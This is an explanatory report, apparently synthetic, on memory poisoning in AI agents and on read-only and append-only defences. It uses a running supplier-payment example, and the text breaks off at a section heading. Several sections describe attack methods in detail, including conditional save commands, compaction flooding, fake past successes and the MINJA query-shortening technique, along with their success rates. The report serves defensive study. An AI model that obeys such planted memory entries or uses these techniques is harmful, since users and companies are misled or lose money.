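# Read-only knowledge stores and append-only logs for protecting an AI agent's memory

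## What an agent's state is, and what read-only and append-only mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as file access, email or payments. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes influence what they do later. An outsider can plant false or harmful content in the notes, which security researchers call memory poisoning, and the agent can damage them itself by rewriting and condensing them. Read-only knowledge stores and append-only logs are a safeguard against both. The agent can consult reference material that it cannot change, and it records what it learns only by adding to a log whose existing entries it cannot change.

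### Why the model needs stored text

Engineers divide an agent into the model and the harness, which is the software that runs the model, passes it text, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness", which became popular early that year. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness must do four things during a task: run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model tools; decide what enters and leaves the model's input; and apply controls, such as limits and checks.

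The division matters for memory because the model is only a function. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output, and makes the harness responsible for where state is stored. Producing an answer does not alter the function. OpenAI accordingly describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request. The user sees one continuous conversation, but the model receives the whole transcript again with each request, a little longer each time.

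Both companies also offer to keep the transcript on their own servers, but the model still has to process it again, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input again. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can write the earlier replies in a transcript themselves. The model has no separate copy of its replies, so it can't check whether it gave an answer that appears in the transcript.

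The context window limits how long a transcript can grow. It is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a single request can use, counting input, output and any reasoning in between. When a long job would exceed this limit, the harness drops older text or has the model condense it into a summary. The remaining text and any summary are lost when the session ends. In a blog post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

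Anything an agent needs to keep must therefore be stored as text outside the model and put back into the input later. In this report, long-term memory means this stored text. Researchers also study memory inside a model's parameters or hidden states, but file permissions and logs can't protect those. In many agents the store is simple. For example, *Memory overview*, part of the documentation for the agent system OpenClaw, describes plain text files in a folder and adds that "there is no hidden state".

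Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe the cycle as three operations on a memory M. Formation takes something the agent has just seen or produced, such as a tool's output or a partial plan, and turns part of it into candidate entries. Evolution works the candidates into the store: it merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards what looks useless. Retrieval picks out the entries that bear on the present task. The agent's next action then depends on three inputs:

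aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

Here π is the agent's decision rule, oₜ the current observation, mₜ the retrieved memory and Q the task. The formula does not distinguish a true sentence in mₜ from a false one, or a trusted colleague's note from a line in a stranger's email. That distinction has to come from a label in the text or a check outside the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents commonly retrieve stored entries without verifying their origin and treat them as trusted knowledge. One exception is OpenClaw, which documents a rule that keeps memory files out of the automatic context if its records mark them as untrusted.

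### What the store contains

Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory consists of statements about the user or the world, such as a preference, a company policy or a supplier's bank account. Experience memory records past actions and how they turned out. Procedural memory contains step-by-step instructions for a task, which the agent can load and follow when a similar task comes up. They say an attacker can do the most harm by targeting procedural memory, because it directs what the agent does, whereas facts and past cases only inform its reasoning.

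Researchers don't agree on these labels. Hu and colleagues have no separate procedural category and count skills as a form of experience. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) borrows its categories from psychology: working memory for the current context, episodic memory for particular events, semantic memory for general knowledge, and procedural memory for skills. In its example, a support agent that has handled hundreds of returns condenses them into a rule about which customers qualify for an express replacement. Condensing past records into shorter notes or general lessons is called consolidation. The division by Dash and colleagues is more useful for discussing permissions, since a company may well want tighter control over the agent's instructions than over its recollections.

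Besides memory, the harness may give the model instruction files written by people. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads such a file at the start of every session, along with notes the model has written for itself. The model treats both as context, not as enforced configuration, so it may edit the supplier register even if an instruction file forbids it. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, the developer needs a mechanism outside the model.

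An agent also has saved task state, the material it needs to resume an unfinished job. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, lists conversation history, plans, scratch-pads, checkpoints, logs and generated files, and puts memory records in the same store. In the broad sense, an agent's state is every piece of stored text that a later step may depend on. The parts differ in who writes them and how much harm a wrong line can do, which are reasons to give them different permissions.

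### What the permission words mean

A memory store that is read-only for one agent may still be writable by others. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how a developer can attach a memory store, which is a collection of text documents, to an agent's session as a folder and make that folder read-only. The file system then rejects the agent's attempts to write there. But the developer can still edit every document through the programming interface or a web console, and another session with write access to the same store can change what the first one reads. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests combining a store for the whole organisation that agents can only read with a store for each user that they can also write. The content of a read-only store may therefore change daily, and its quality depends on the people and systems that can still write to it.

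A reference store is one that the agent may read but not change, and that a person or another system maintains. It resembles the document collections used in retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software looks up passages for the model to draw on. Hu and colleagues say that such collections are traditionally static and come from outside, while agent memory grows out of the agent's own activity. They concede that the distinction is less clear in newer systems.

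In an append-only log, entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Corrections are added as new entries. A new entry that declares an earlier one no longer valid is a revocation, and the earlier entry remains readable. Here too, the rule may not apply to everyone, since a log that is append-only for the agent may be an ordinary editable file for the server's administrator. The rule also doesn't limit what a new entry may contain.

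"Immutable" describes a single object that never changes once written, though someone may still be able to delete it. Product documentation uses the word more loosely. Anthropic says that each change to a memory creates an immutable version, which gives a developer a history to inspect and restore from. Here, "immutable" means only that an ordinary edit will not overwrite the old text. A command in the same interface can scrub the content from an old version while keeping the record of who did what and when. Past versions may also disappear after 30 days, and deleting the store deletes its history. There are good reasons to allow all of this, such as leaked passwords and users' requests for deletion.

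The remaining two terms concern people who break the rules. In a tamper-evident record, changes to past entries can be detected but not necessarily prevented. Detection requires checking the record against something the culprit could not also alter, such as a log checkpoint, a short signed value that identifies the log's entire contents at one moment. Nobody could change a tamper-proof record, including administrators, people with stolen passwords and people with access to the physical disk. Hardly any system can guarantee this. *Secure agent memory and state*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls for two more modest controls: tamper detection each time the agent reads its memory, and an append-only history for investigating suspected poisoning. A system can have either one without the other.

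When these are combined, the agent reads a reference store K that it cannot change and appends what happens to a log L, so Lₜ₊₁ is Lₜ followed by one new entry. The agent works mostly from derived memory D = g(K, L), a set of summaries, lessons and indexes computed from K and L. Merging and discarding, which Hu and colleagues call evolution, happen in D and never in L. If a summary turns out to be bad, someone can throw it away and compute it again, because its sources are still there. The new version may be worded differently if g involves a language model.

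Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a production system with much of this design, though its engineers had a different aim. They wanted interfaces that would outlast any particular harness, because the assumptions built into a harness become outdated as models improve. The session is an append-only log stored outside both the harness and the model's context window. The harness fetches parts of the log and may trim or rearrange them before the model sees them. The engineers argue that irreversible choices about what to keep can lead to failures, because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. The same reasoning applies to keeping a record of where a claim came from.

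### An agent that pays suppliers

From here on, this report uses the hypothetical example of a company with an agent that pays its suppliers. The finance staff maintain a supplier register, which lists each supplier's bank account. The agent can read the register but not change it. Over several sessions, the agent's log accumulates eight entries.

| Entry | What happens | Where the content comes from |
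|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent receives the task of paying supplier S | A member of the finance staff |
| 2 | It reads the supplier register | The reference store |
| 3 | It reads the invoice | A document from the supplier |
| 4 | It makes the payment | The payment system's reply |
| 5 | An outside email says that S has a new bank account | An unknown sender |
| 6 | The agent's summary gives the new account as a fact | The model |
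| 7 | The agent drafts a payment to the new account | The model |
| 8 | A person revokes entry 5 | A member of the finance staff |

The first four entries are routine, and the money goes to the account in the register. Entry 5 accurately records that an email arrived and what it claimed. The damage happens in entry 6, where the model summarizes the session and changes "an email says that S has a new account" to "S has a new account". The summary omits the entry's provenance, which is the record of who supplied a piece of information and through which channel.

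Some weeks later a new invoice from S comes in. The session starts empty, the harness loads the summary, and the model drafts a payment to the account given there. The register is unchanged and still shows the right account. Its protection worked but didn't help, because the agent had a note that seemed to settle which account to pay. Before the payment goes out, a colleague in finance calls S, learns that S has not changed banks, and revokes entry 5.

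In effect, entry 6 promoted the email from something merely recorded to something the agent may act on, though no one had decided that it should. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls deciding when a particular record becomes general knowledge "the hard question" of memory design. Entry 8 names only entry 5, so the summary and the draft remain unchanged, and the append-only rule does not cover what should happen to them.

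### Changed, false or missing

Three questions about this log are easy to confuse. One is whether somebody could change an entry unnoticed. For example, an insider with access to the server might replace the amount in entry 4. Permissions make that harder, and techniques such as hash chains, which tie each entry to the one before it, can make it detectable.

A memory entry can be false even if nobody has tampered with it. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) models an agent's memory as append-only and considers two attackers. One can insert entries directly into the database but cannot alter or delete any. The other is a legitimate user who feeds the agent false claims through the normal channel. As a first defence, the server uses a secret key to compute a tag for each legitimate entry from its content, session and time, and the agent ignores entries without a valid tag. This stops the first attacker,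 who does not have the key, but the user's false claims still receive valid tags, so *SMSR* adds a second, statistical defence to limit the harm they do. A valid tag shows that an entry is the one the server accepted, not that it is true. In the payment example, entries 5 and 6 could both carry valid tags and the account would still be wrong.

A log can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent made a second payment between entries 4 and 5 and the harness never recorded it. All eight entries could be intact and accurate, yet a reader who relied on the log would get the company's bank balance wrong. Tags on single entries don't reveal even the removal of an existing entry, because its tag is removed with it and the other entries remain valid. A chain can reveal that kind of gap, but not an event that was never recorded. In most agents the harness does the recording; in Anthropic's managed system,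 for example, the harness sends each event to the session log. To find the unrecorded payment, an auditor would need a record written by a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as the bank's own statement.

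## How attackers get false entries into an agent's memory

In the payment example, a false account number got into the agent's notes through a stranger's email, without any break-in. Attackers can do this deliberately, and several research groups have measured how often it works.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The effect usually ends with the session, but memory poisoning lasts longer because the agent stores the attacker's text and reads it again later. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, who points out that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

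Some attackers inject an instruction telling the agent to save something, which is a prompt injection with a lasting effect. Others give no instruction and plant a false statement that looks useful, which may be enough to make the agent save it.

The delay also makes the attack harder to notice. A researcher who examined 2,614 simulated attack runs explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Tests of individual steps alone could miss these attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions.

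According to Dash and colleagues, an attack works only if the agent writes something to long-term memory, the written text contains what the attacker wants, and a later session retrieves the text and acts on it. In the payment example, the attack would fail if the agent never saved the email, if its summary left out the account number, or if the next session consulted the register and never opened the summary. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker can only place text where the agent will read it. The attacker can't see or edit the memory, doesn't know which model is running and can't pose as the user.

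### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to its memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines the stored content.

The simplest method is to put an explicit instruction in a document the agent reads. Users ask agents to remember things, and the model can mistake a line in the document for such a request. It then stores the text as given, without checking whether it is worth keeping. An attacker can write a direct command, or one that tells the agent to save the text only after the user gives a common reply such as "yes". The user thinks the reply answers a question from the agent and never learns about the save.

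Many agents also save information without being asked. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, tells the model to keep whatever seems relevant or important, and the model applies this policy to everything it reads. An attacker therefore does not need to give a command, only to supply a statement that resembles useful knowledge, such as a network rule, a user's preference or a supplier's change of bank. An attacker can also write a record of a task that never took place, in the format the agent uses for its own past cases, and include the harmful step among those that supposedly succeeded.

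A third channel is compaction, in which the harness has the model condense the history into memory when the context window fills up or a session ends. The model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can spread several versions of the same claim across a document to get it into the summary. The attacker can also make the document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window.

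Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. The agent starts saving a skill when it recognizes something in its work as reusable, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error. If an attacker gets the agent to take a harmful step during the task, such as fetching settings from the wrong server, that step becomes part of the procedure. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, saves skills this way, but OpenClaw does not.

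The text that plants a false entry may be invisible to people. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration in which the security firm Forcepoint poisoned a travel assistant through a web page. The assistant's browser tool downloaded the page, and a separate program extracted all its text for the model, including passages hidden from visitors. The assistant stored the hidden text as a useful fact and later recommended a fake travel provider.

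### Weaknesses in the model, the prompts and the system

Dash and colleagues trace the four channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens with no structural boundary between them and can't reliably identify the source of a passage. Two more are in the prompts. The policy on what to save is vague, and the compaction prompt contains no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

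The remaining five concern the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the storage itself.
- User messages, documents, tool outputs and old memories all share one context.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens.
- Nobody inspects a new procedure before the agent stores it.
- Some agents revise their own procedures and count every run without an error as confirmation, so later versions build on a harmful step.

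A company that rents a model can do little about the first two weaknesses, but it can rewrite its prompts and put controls, such as file permissions, in front of the memory store. File permissions work even when the model has mistaken an attacker's sentence for the user's.

### Early tests and their critics

Early experiments gave the attacker considerable access. In the 2024 attack AgentPoison, the attacker could insert entries directly into the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account, provided that all users of the agent share one memory.

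One attack targets an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. The harness stores each question with the agent's reasoning and retrieves similar past cases as examples. The attacker asks ordinary questions about one patient and adds a false explanation for why the agent should look under another patient's number. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the harness stores both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the explanation, until the stored question looks harmless and the false link remains only in the stored reasoning. When another user asks about the first patient, the harness retrieves these cases, and the agent follows their reasoning and looks up the wrong record.

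Dong and colleagues tested the MINJA attack on a health agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries put a malicious record into memory, and 76.8% of later queries about the attacker's chosen target produced the malicious reasoning. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed in the health and shopping tests, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

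Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, objected that these conditions were idealized. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient. With the six entries, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The agent retrieved only three entries per question, and the legitimate ones tended to displace the poisoned ones or outweigh them as examples. When the researchers let the agent retrieve ten entries and raised the number of attack queries from two to four, the success rates rose to 38% and 27.27%, respectively.

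The objection has some force, but the two sets of results are hard to compare. Sunil and colleagues tested a single pair of patients and sent at most four attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues used fifteen for each pair in their health-record tests. The agents Dong and colleagues attacked also had legitimate entries, because the attack queries were mixed with 50 harmless ones, though none of these concerned the victim. When they raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 in a further test, the success rate dropped from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records but stayed above 80% on another and in the shopping test. Having many correct entries about the same subject seems to protect an agent, because they compete with the false one for retrieval. A payment agent would have few such entries about a new supplier.

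Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that a personal assistant serves one person, so a MINJA attacker would need that person's login. They therefore attacked through incoming email. In their leading example, which is similar to the supplier example, a message claims that a colleague has a new email address, the agent stores the claim, and the user's next message to the colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, about 98% of the attempts got the payload into memory, and about 60% of the attacks later took effect. Torres and colleagues note that agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction, which largely explains the 98% figure.

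### The MPBench results

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure whether an attack gets into an agent's memory and whether it then influences a later response. It contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, covering work with files, web pages, email, calendars, Slack messages, scripts and skills. In each attack case, the agent performs a task that exposes it to malicious content. A second model then checks whether an equivalent of the attacker's instruction has reached the memory store. If it has, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the researchers look for the instruction's influence on the response. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

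In the table below, "written" is the share of cases in which malicious content reached memory, and "used" is the share of those cases in which it influenced the later session.

| Attack | OpenClaw, written | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, written | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command with a condition | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
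| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The averages weight each kind of attack equally. "Used" counts only cases in which the write succeeded, so the rate of complete attacks is lower than either average. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results puts it at about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

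Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap must come from their harnesses, prompts and settings. Dash and colleagues point to two differences in how the agents write to memory. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that an attacker's text easily reaches. They attribute the gap in later use to how each agent retrieves its notes. Hermes copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is present whatever the user asks. They describe OpenClaw as retrieving memory only when the model calls a search tool. They did not change these features one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

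The features that make Hermes easier to poison are meant to make it more useful. An agent that saves few notes and seldom consults them is safer but benefits less from them.

These figures are for GPT-OSS-120B, and another model might save more or less. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the malicious content appeared next to the user's request, labelled as external data, and the agent was told not to trust it. A real agent would fetch such content with a tool and might get no warning. On the other hand, the follow-up question always concerned the subject of the planted entry, and a real user may not ask about it for months, if ever.

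### Why filters miss plausible entries

Developers can try to block poisoned text with software that detects prompt injections. Dash and colleagues tested four such programs. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as its judge. It caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless cases. PIGuard caught 38.33% of the attacks with even fewer false alarms. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45% of the harmless cases, and DataFilter caught only 23% while flagging more than half of the harmless cases.

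Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a burden. If one document in a thousand were malicious, PromptArmor would produce about fifteen false alarms for every attack it caught.

The overall rates don't show how much detection varied by kind of attack. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command to save or suspicious repetition, but only 42.50% of those that resemble ordinary content, such as false facts, invented successes and harmful steps in procedures. PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks, caught more of these inconspicuous attacks than any other detector but still missed over half. They are hard to detect because a false sentence about a supplier's new bank account, for example, can be worded exactly like a true one.

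Sunil and colleagues had the same difficulty with a filter that gives each candidate entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were poisoned. The model's confidence in an entry was a poor guide to whether the entry was safe.

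Some attacks can't be recognized from a single entry at all. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, sort memory corruption into three levels:

- **Level 1** is a single entry that is harmful as it stands, such as a false address for a company's server.
- **Level 2** spreads the harmful claim over several entries. One message might mention that supplier S is changing banks, another that transfers to the old account take longer, and a third might give the new account number. Each looks plausible, and the agent draws the wrong conclusion when it retrieves them together.
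- **Level 3** is an entry that has no effect until a particular situation arises. An example is a rule about who should receive a copy of the month-end financial report.

Gao and colleagues wrote 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten models. Without any defence, the poisoned memory produced the response the attacker wanted in 62.55% of cases overall, and in 45.37%, 51.73% and 76.72% at Levels 1, 2 and 3. Adding a check that compares each new entry with what is already known before storing it reduced the rates at the three levels to 4.77%, 22.54% and 27.80%. A combination of several defences reduced the rates to 3.94%, 11.64% and 14.16%, and hardly affected the models' accuracy on clean tasks.

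These are substantial improvements, and such checks are well worth using. But they happen when an entry is written, before anyone knows which other entries will accompany it or what task the agent will be doing. Level 2 attacks also depend on the agent retrieving all the pieces together. With write-time defences in place, 38.59% of these attacks got their pieces into memory but failed at retrieval. When the agent did retrieve the full set, the pieces caused the harmful response 83.6% of the time.

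Gao and colleagues also compared sources of false content. Tool outputs and messages from other agents led to more corruption than the user's own input. This is a problem for companies that connect several agents, since one agent's output may be stored in another's memory.

### Attacks on real products

Businesses have already tried to plant entries in the memory of commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button opens the visitor's assistant with a prepared prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries and found free tools for making them. The figures don't show how many of these attempts led assistants to store the entries or change their recommendations. Microsoft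 filed the practice under AML.T0080 and AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Security researchers have demonstrated more intrusive attacks. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a now-fixed method of compromising the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code. It let an attacker influence stored memory and other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. Habler warns that a poisoned entry usually spreads, because sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that take over part of a task) share context. Dash and colleagues also list demonstrations from 2025 against Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock.

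Except for the promotional buttons, these cases are demonstrations by researchers. In November 2026, O'Flaherty described memory poisoning as a technique that researchers were now warning about. This evidence does not show how often criminals use it. Criminal attacks could also be hard to count, because a planted entry may go unused for months, and a company whose agent does not record the sources of its notes could have trouble finding the cause of a wrong payment.

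### What the two permissions block

An outsider can't use any of the four channels to get text into a reference store that the agent can only read, such as the supplier register. Read-only access protects more if the company also keeps the agent's procedures in the store and lets the agent load them only from there. A poisoned task then can't become a procedure that later sessions follow, and the agent can't build on a harmful step by revising it. However, the agent learns more slowly because a person has to approve each new procedure.

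The append-only log blocks much less, because all four channels can work by adding text. It does stop an attacker from getting the agent to overwrite or delete a correct entry, and it keeps the original email when the model writes a misleading summary of it.

| Channel | Read-only reference store | Append-only log and the memory derived from it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Shut | Open |
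| Standing policy on what to save | Shut | Open |
| Compaction | Shut | Open, but the source entries survive |
| Experience turned into procedure | Shut | Open if the agent may load procedures from its own notes |

The way the agent reads the log also affects how vulnerable it is. Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of memory store and found the most corruption in the one that keeps incoming text as intact chunks. A store that breaks text into separate facts was more resistant because it diluted the malicious content. An append-only log also keeps incoming text intact, because it has to be a faithful record. If the harness feeds raw log entries into the model's context, the attacker's wording arrives undiluted.

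## How an agent spoils its own memory without an attacker

An agent can also corrupt its notes during ordinary work. Attackers exploit compaction, the condensing of records, to get false claims into memory, but compaction can do harm even when every record is true and there is no attacker.

### What happens at each rewrite

In a typical round of consolidation, the harness gives a model the agent's current notes and the records of its latest work. The model decides which records belong together and writes a summary or lesson for each group. It also revises or merges older notes on the same subjects. The harness then saves the result over the old notes, and the next round starts from there:

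Dₜ₊₁ = c(Dₜ, eₜ₊₁)

Here D is the set of notes, e the newest records and c the model's rewriting. Older records don't appear in the formula, so once the model has left out a detail, later rounds can't restore it unless it comes up again. A mistake in the notes becomes part of the input to every later round.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states the loss formally. Let X be the original text, Z a condensed version of it, and A the answer to some future question. Then

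I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than its source does. The model also has to write the summary before it knows the questions, which often depend on details that looked minor at the time, such as exact values, units, dates, negations and rejected options.

An agent can lose a detail simply because its summary grows too long, even if neither the model nor the user classed that detail as unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one such detail, a user's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that a model kept rewriting. In session 8, the brand appeared 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the brand appeared 93% of the way through. The next rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut text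 from the end, including the brand.

Details that stay in the notes can also become wrong. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks notes through repeated consolidation and finds growing errors about when something happened and whether it was planned or done. Other settings also varied between rounds, so the rewriting may not be the only cause. In a controlled test, replacing a correct note with a distorted one and changing nothing else raised failures by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. If a payment agent's note changed from "S plans to change banks" to "S has changed banks", the agent could send a payment to the wrong bank.

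A detail that survives condensing intact may still be harder to find. *Memory Tax* (2026) gives examples in which a search ranked the condensed notes lower than the original messages. The model had split the evidence across several notes, mixed it with unrelated content or reworded it so that it no longer matched the question.

### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a model only correct records, to rule out bad records as the cause of bad notes. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids of coloured cells and applies it to new grids. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then took it through the same 19 puzzles ten times, with the correct solutions available, and had it update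 its notes after every puzzle. With those notes, it solved only 10. When it condensed all the solutions together instead of one at a time, it solved 18.

The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these puzzles, which appears to be a slip. In the body, 54% is the share solved and 46% the share failed, which fits the count of 10 out of 19.

The contrast shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% after one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% after joint updates. The starting score of 100% also exaggerates the fall, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time even without notes. A larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its attempts without memory gives a fairer comparison. Its average on these was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

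The small drop after one pass is within the normal variation between runs, but the drop after ten passes is not. By then, GPT-5.4 was failing 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail all ten runs about one time in a thousand, so luck can't explain 13 such puzzles.

Notes also became less useful in other settings. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with notes distilled from 8 past tasks but 0.20 with notes from 128, no better than without notes. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems, and the performance of each fell from its peak in at least one setting, though not in all.

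Long inputs did not appear to be the cause, since padding the input to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles changed accuracy by less than four points. Better prompts helped only partly. An automatic prompt search raised accuracy with the damaged notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt it found told the model to treat its notes as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

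### Agents in charge of their own notes

A fixed consolidation procedure might work less well than a capable agent that decides for itself what to keep, so Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent, OpenCode, inspect, revise and delete its notes freely. They ran it with four models and tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
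| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, so its notes still helped. GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle at best and ended five behind. The figures have no error bars, and chance alone would usually put the last of many scores below the best. The 22-point drops for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain that way.

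### Which part of the update does the damage

Rewriting a note in place can erase useful details. GPT-5.4 wrote one note for puzzles in which a large frame surrounds some of the objects and the solver must keep only those inside. Some of the puzzles also required mirroring these objects, and the first version of the note included a formula for doing so. A later version had lost the formula and mentioned recolouring instead. The last version replaced recolouring with shifting the objects. Every version kept the part about the frame.

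To separate the causes of the damage, Zhang and colleagues limited what the model could see or do when it updated its notes after each puzzle. GPT-5.4 then used the notes on new puzzles of the same kinds. These are the results after 400 steps:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite notes in place | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, without editing any | 64.0% |
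| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing: raw solutions kept instead of notes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. The "hidden" notes were hidden only while the model wrote new ones, and it could read all of them when solving a puzzle.

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't support this. Forbidding it gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation of the 43.2% figure over ten runs. The three middle rows have no error bars. Hiding the earlier notes gained another 20 points, and allowing deletion gained 14. Earlier notes seem to influence the model as it writes new ones, so a misunderstanding can spread from note to note even if the model never edits anything. Deleting faulty notes interrupts that spread.

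Hiding the earlier notes makes the model repeat itself. When it processed eight puzzles per update, it wrote almost five times as many notes as when it could see the earlier ones, and they overran the context window before the experiment ended. Accuracy was no better either. Adding and deleting notes did well at this batch size too, with 66% accuracy against 56% for adding alone.

An append-only log preserves the evidence by keeping old entries intact, but the harness doesn't have to show the model all of them each time the model writes a note. The harness can also let the model prune its working notes freely, since their sources stay in the log. Updating the notes less often also helps. When GPT-5.4 rewrote its notes once every 32 puzzles, its accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% when it rewrote them after every puzzle.

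The raw records in this experiment were correct solutions. A real agent's log also contains failed attempts and strangers' emails, so raw records might not do as well there.

### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues examined the notes themselves and found three recurring faults.

**Wrong grouping.** The model may combine records that have little in common. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from six families with different rules, GPT-5.4 had a single note left, an instruction to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the rest. On a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour, the model followed the note, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without the note, it passed all ten with an eight-line program.

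An agent can **overgeneralize** a lesson by dropping the conditions under which it holds. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times on a single task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which could be any numeric property. A payment agent might make the same error by turning "S gives a discount for payment within ten days" into "suppliers give a discount for early payment". Mixing tasks in one set of notes makes this worse. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, an agent that did this accumulated overgeneralized notes about five times as fast as an agent that made fresh notes for each task.

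An agent that sees only a narrow range of tasks may **overfit**, writing notes that describe those particular cases and miss the principle behind them. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, its performance stayed steady on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations. An agent that has processed only S's invoices for a month might assume that all invoices use S's layout.

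### How errors reproduce

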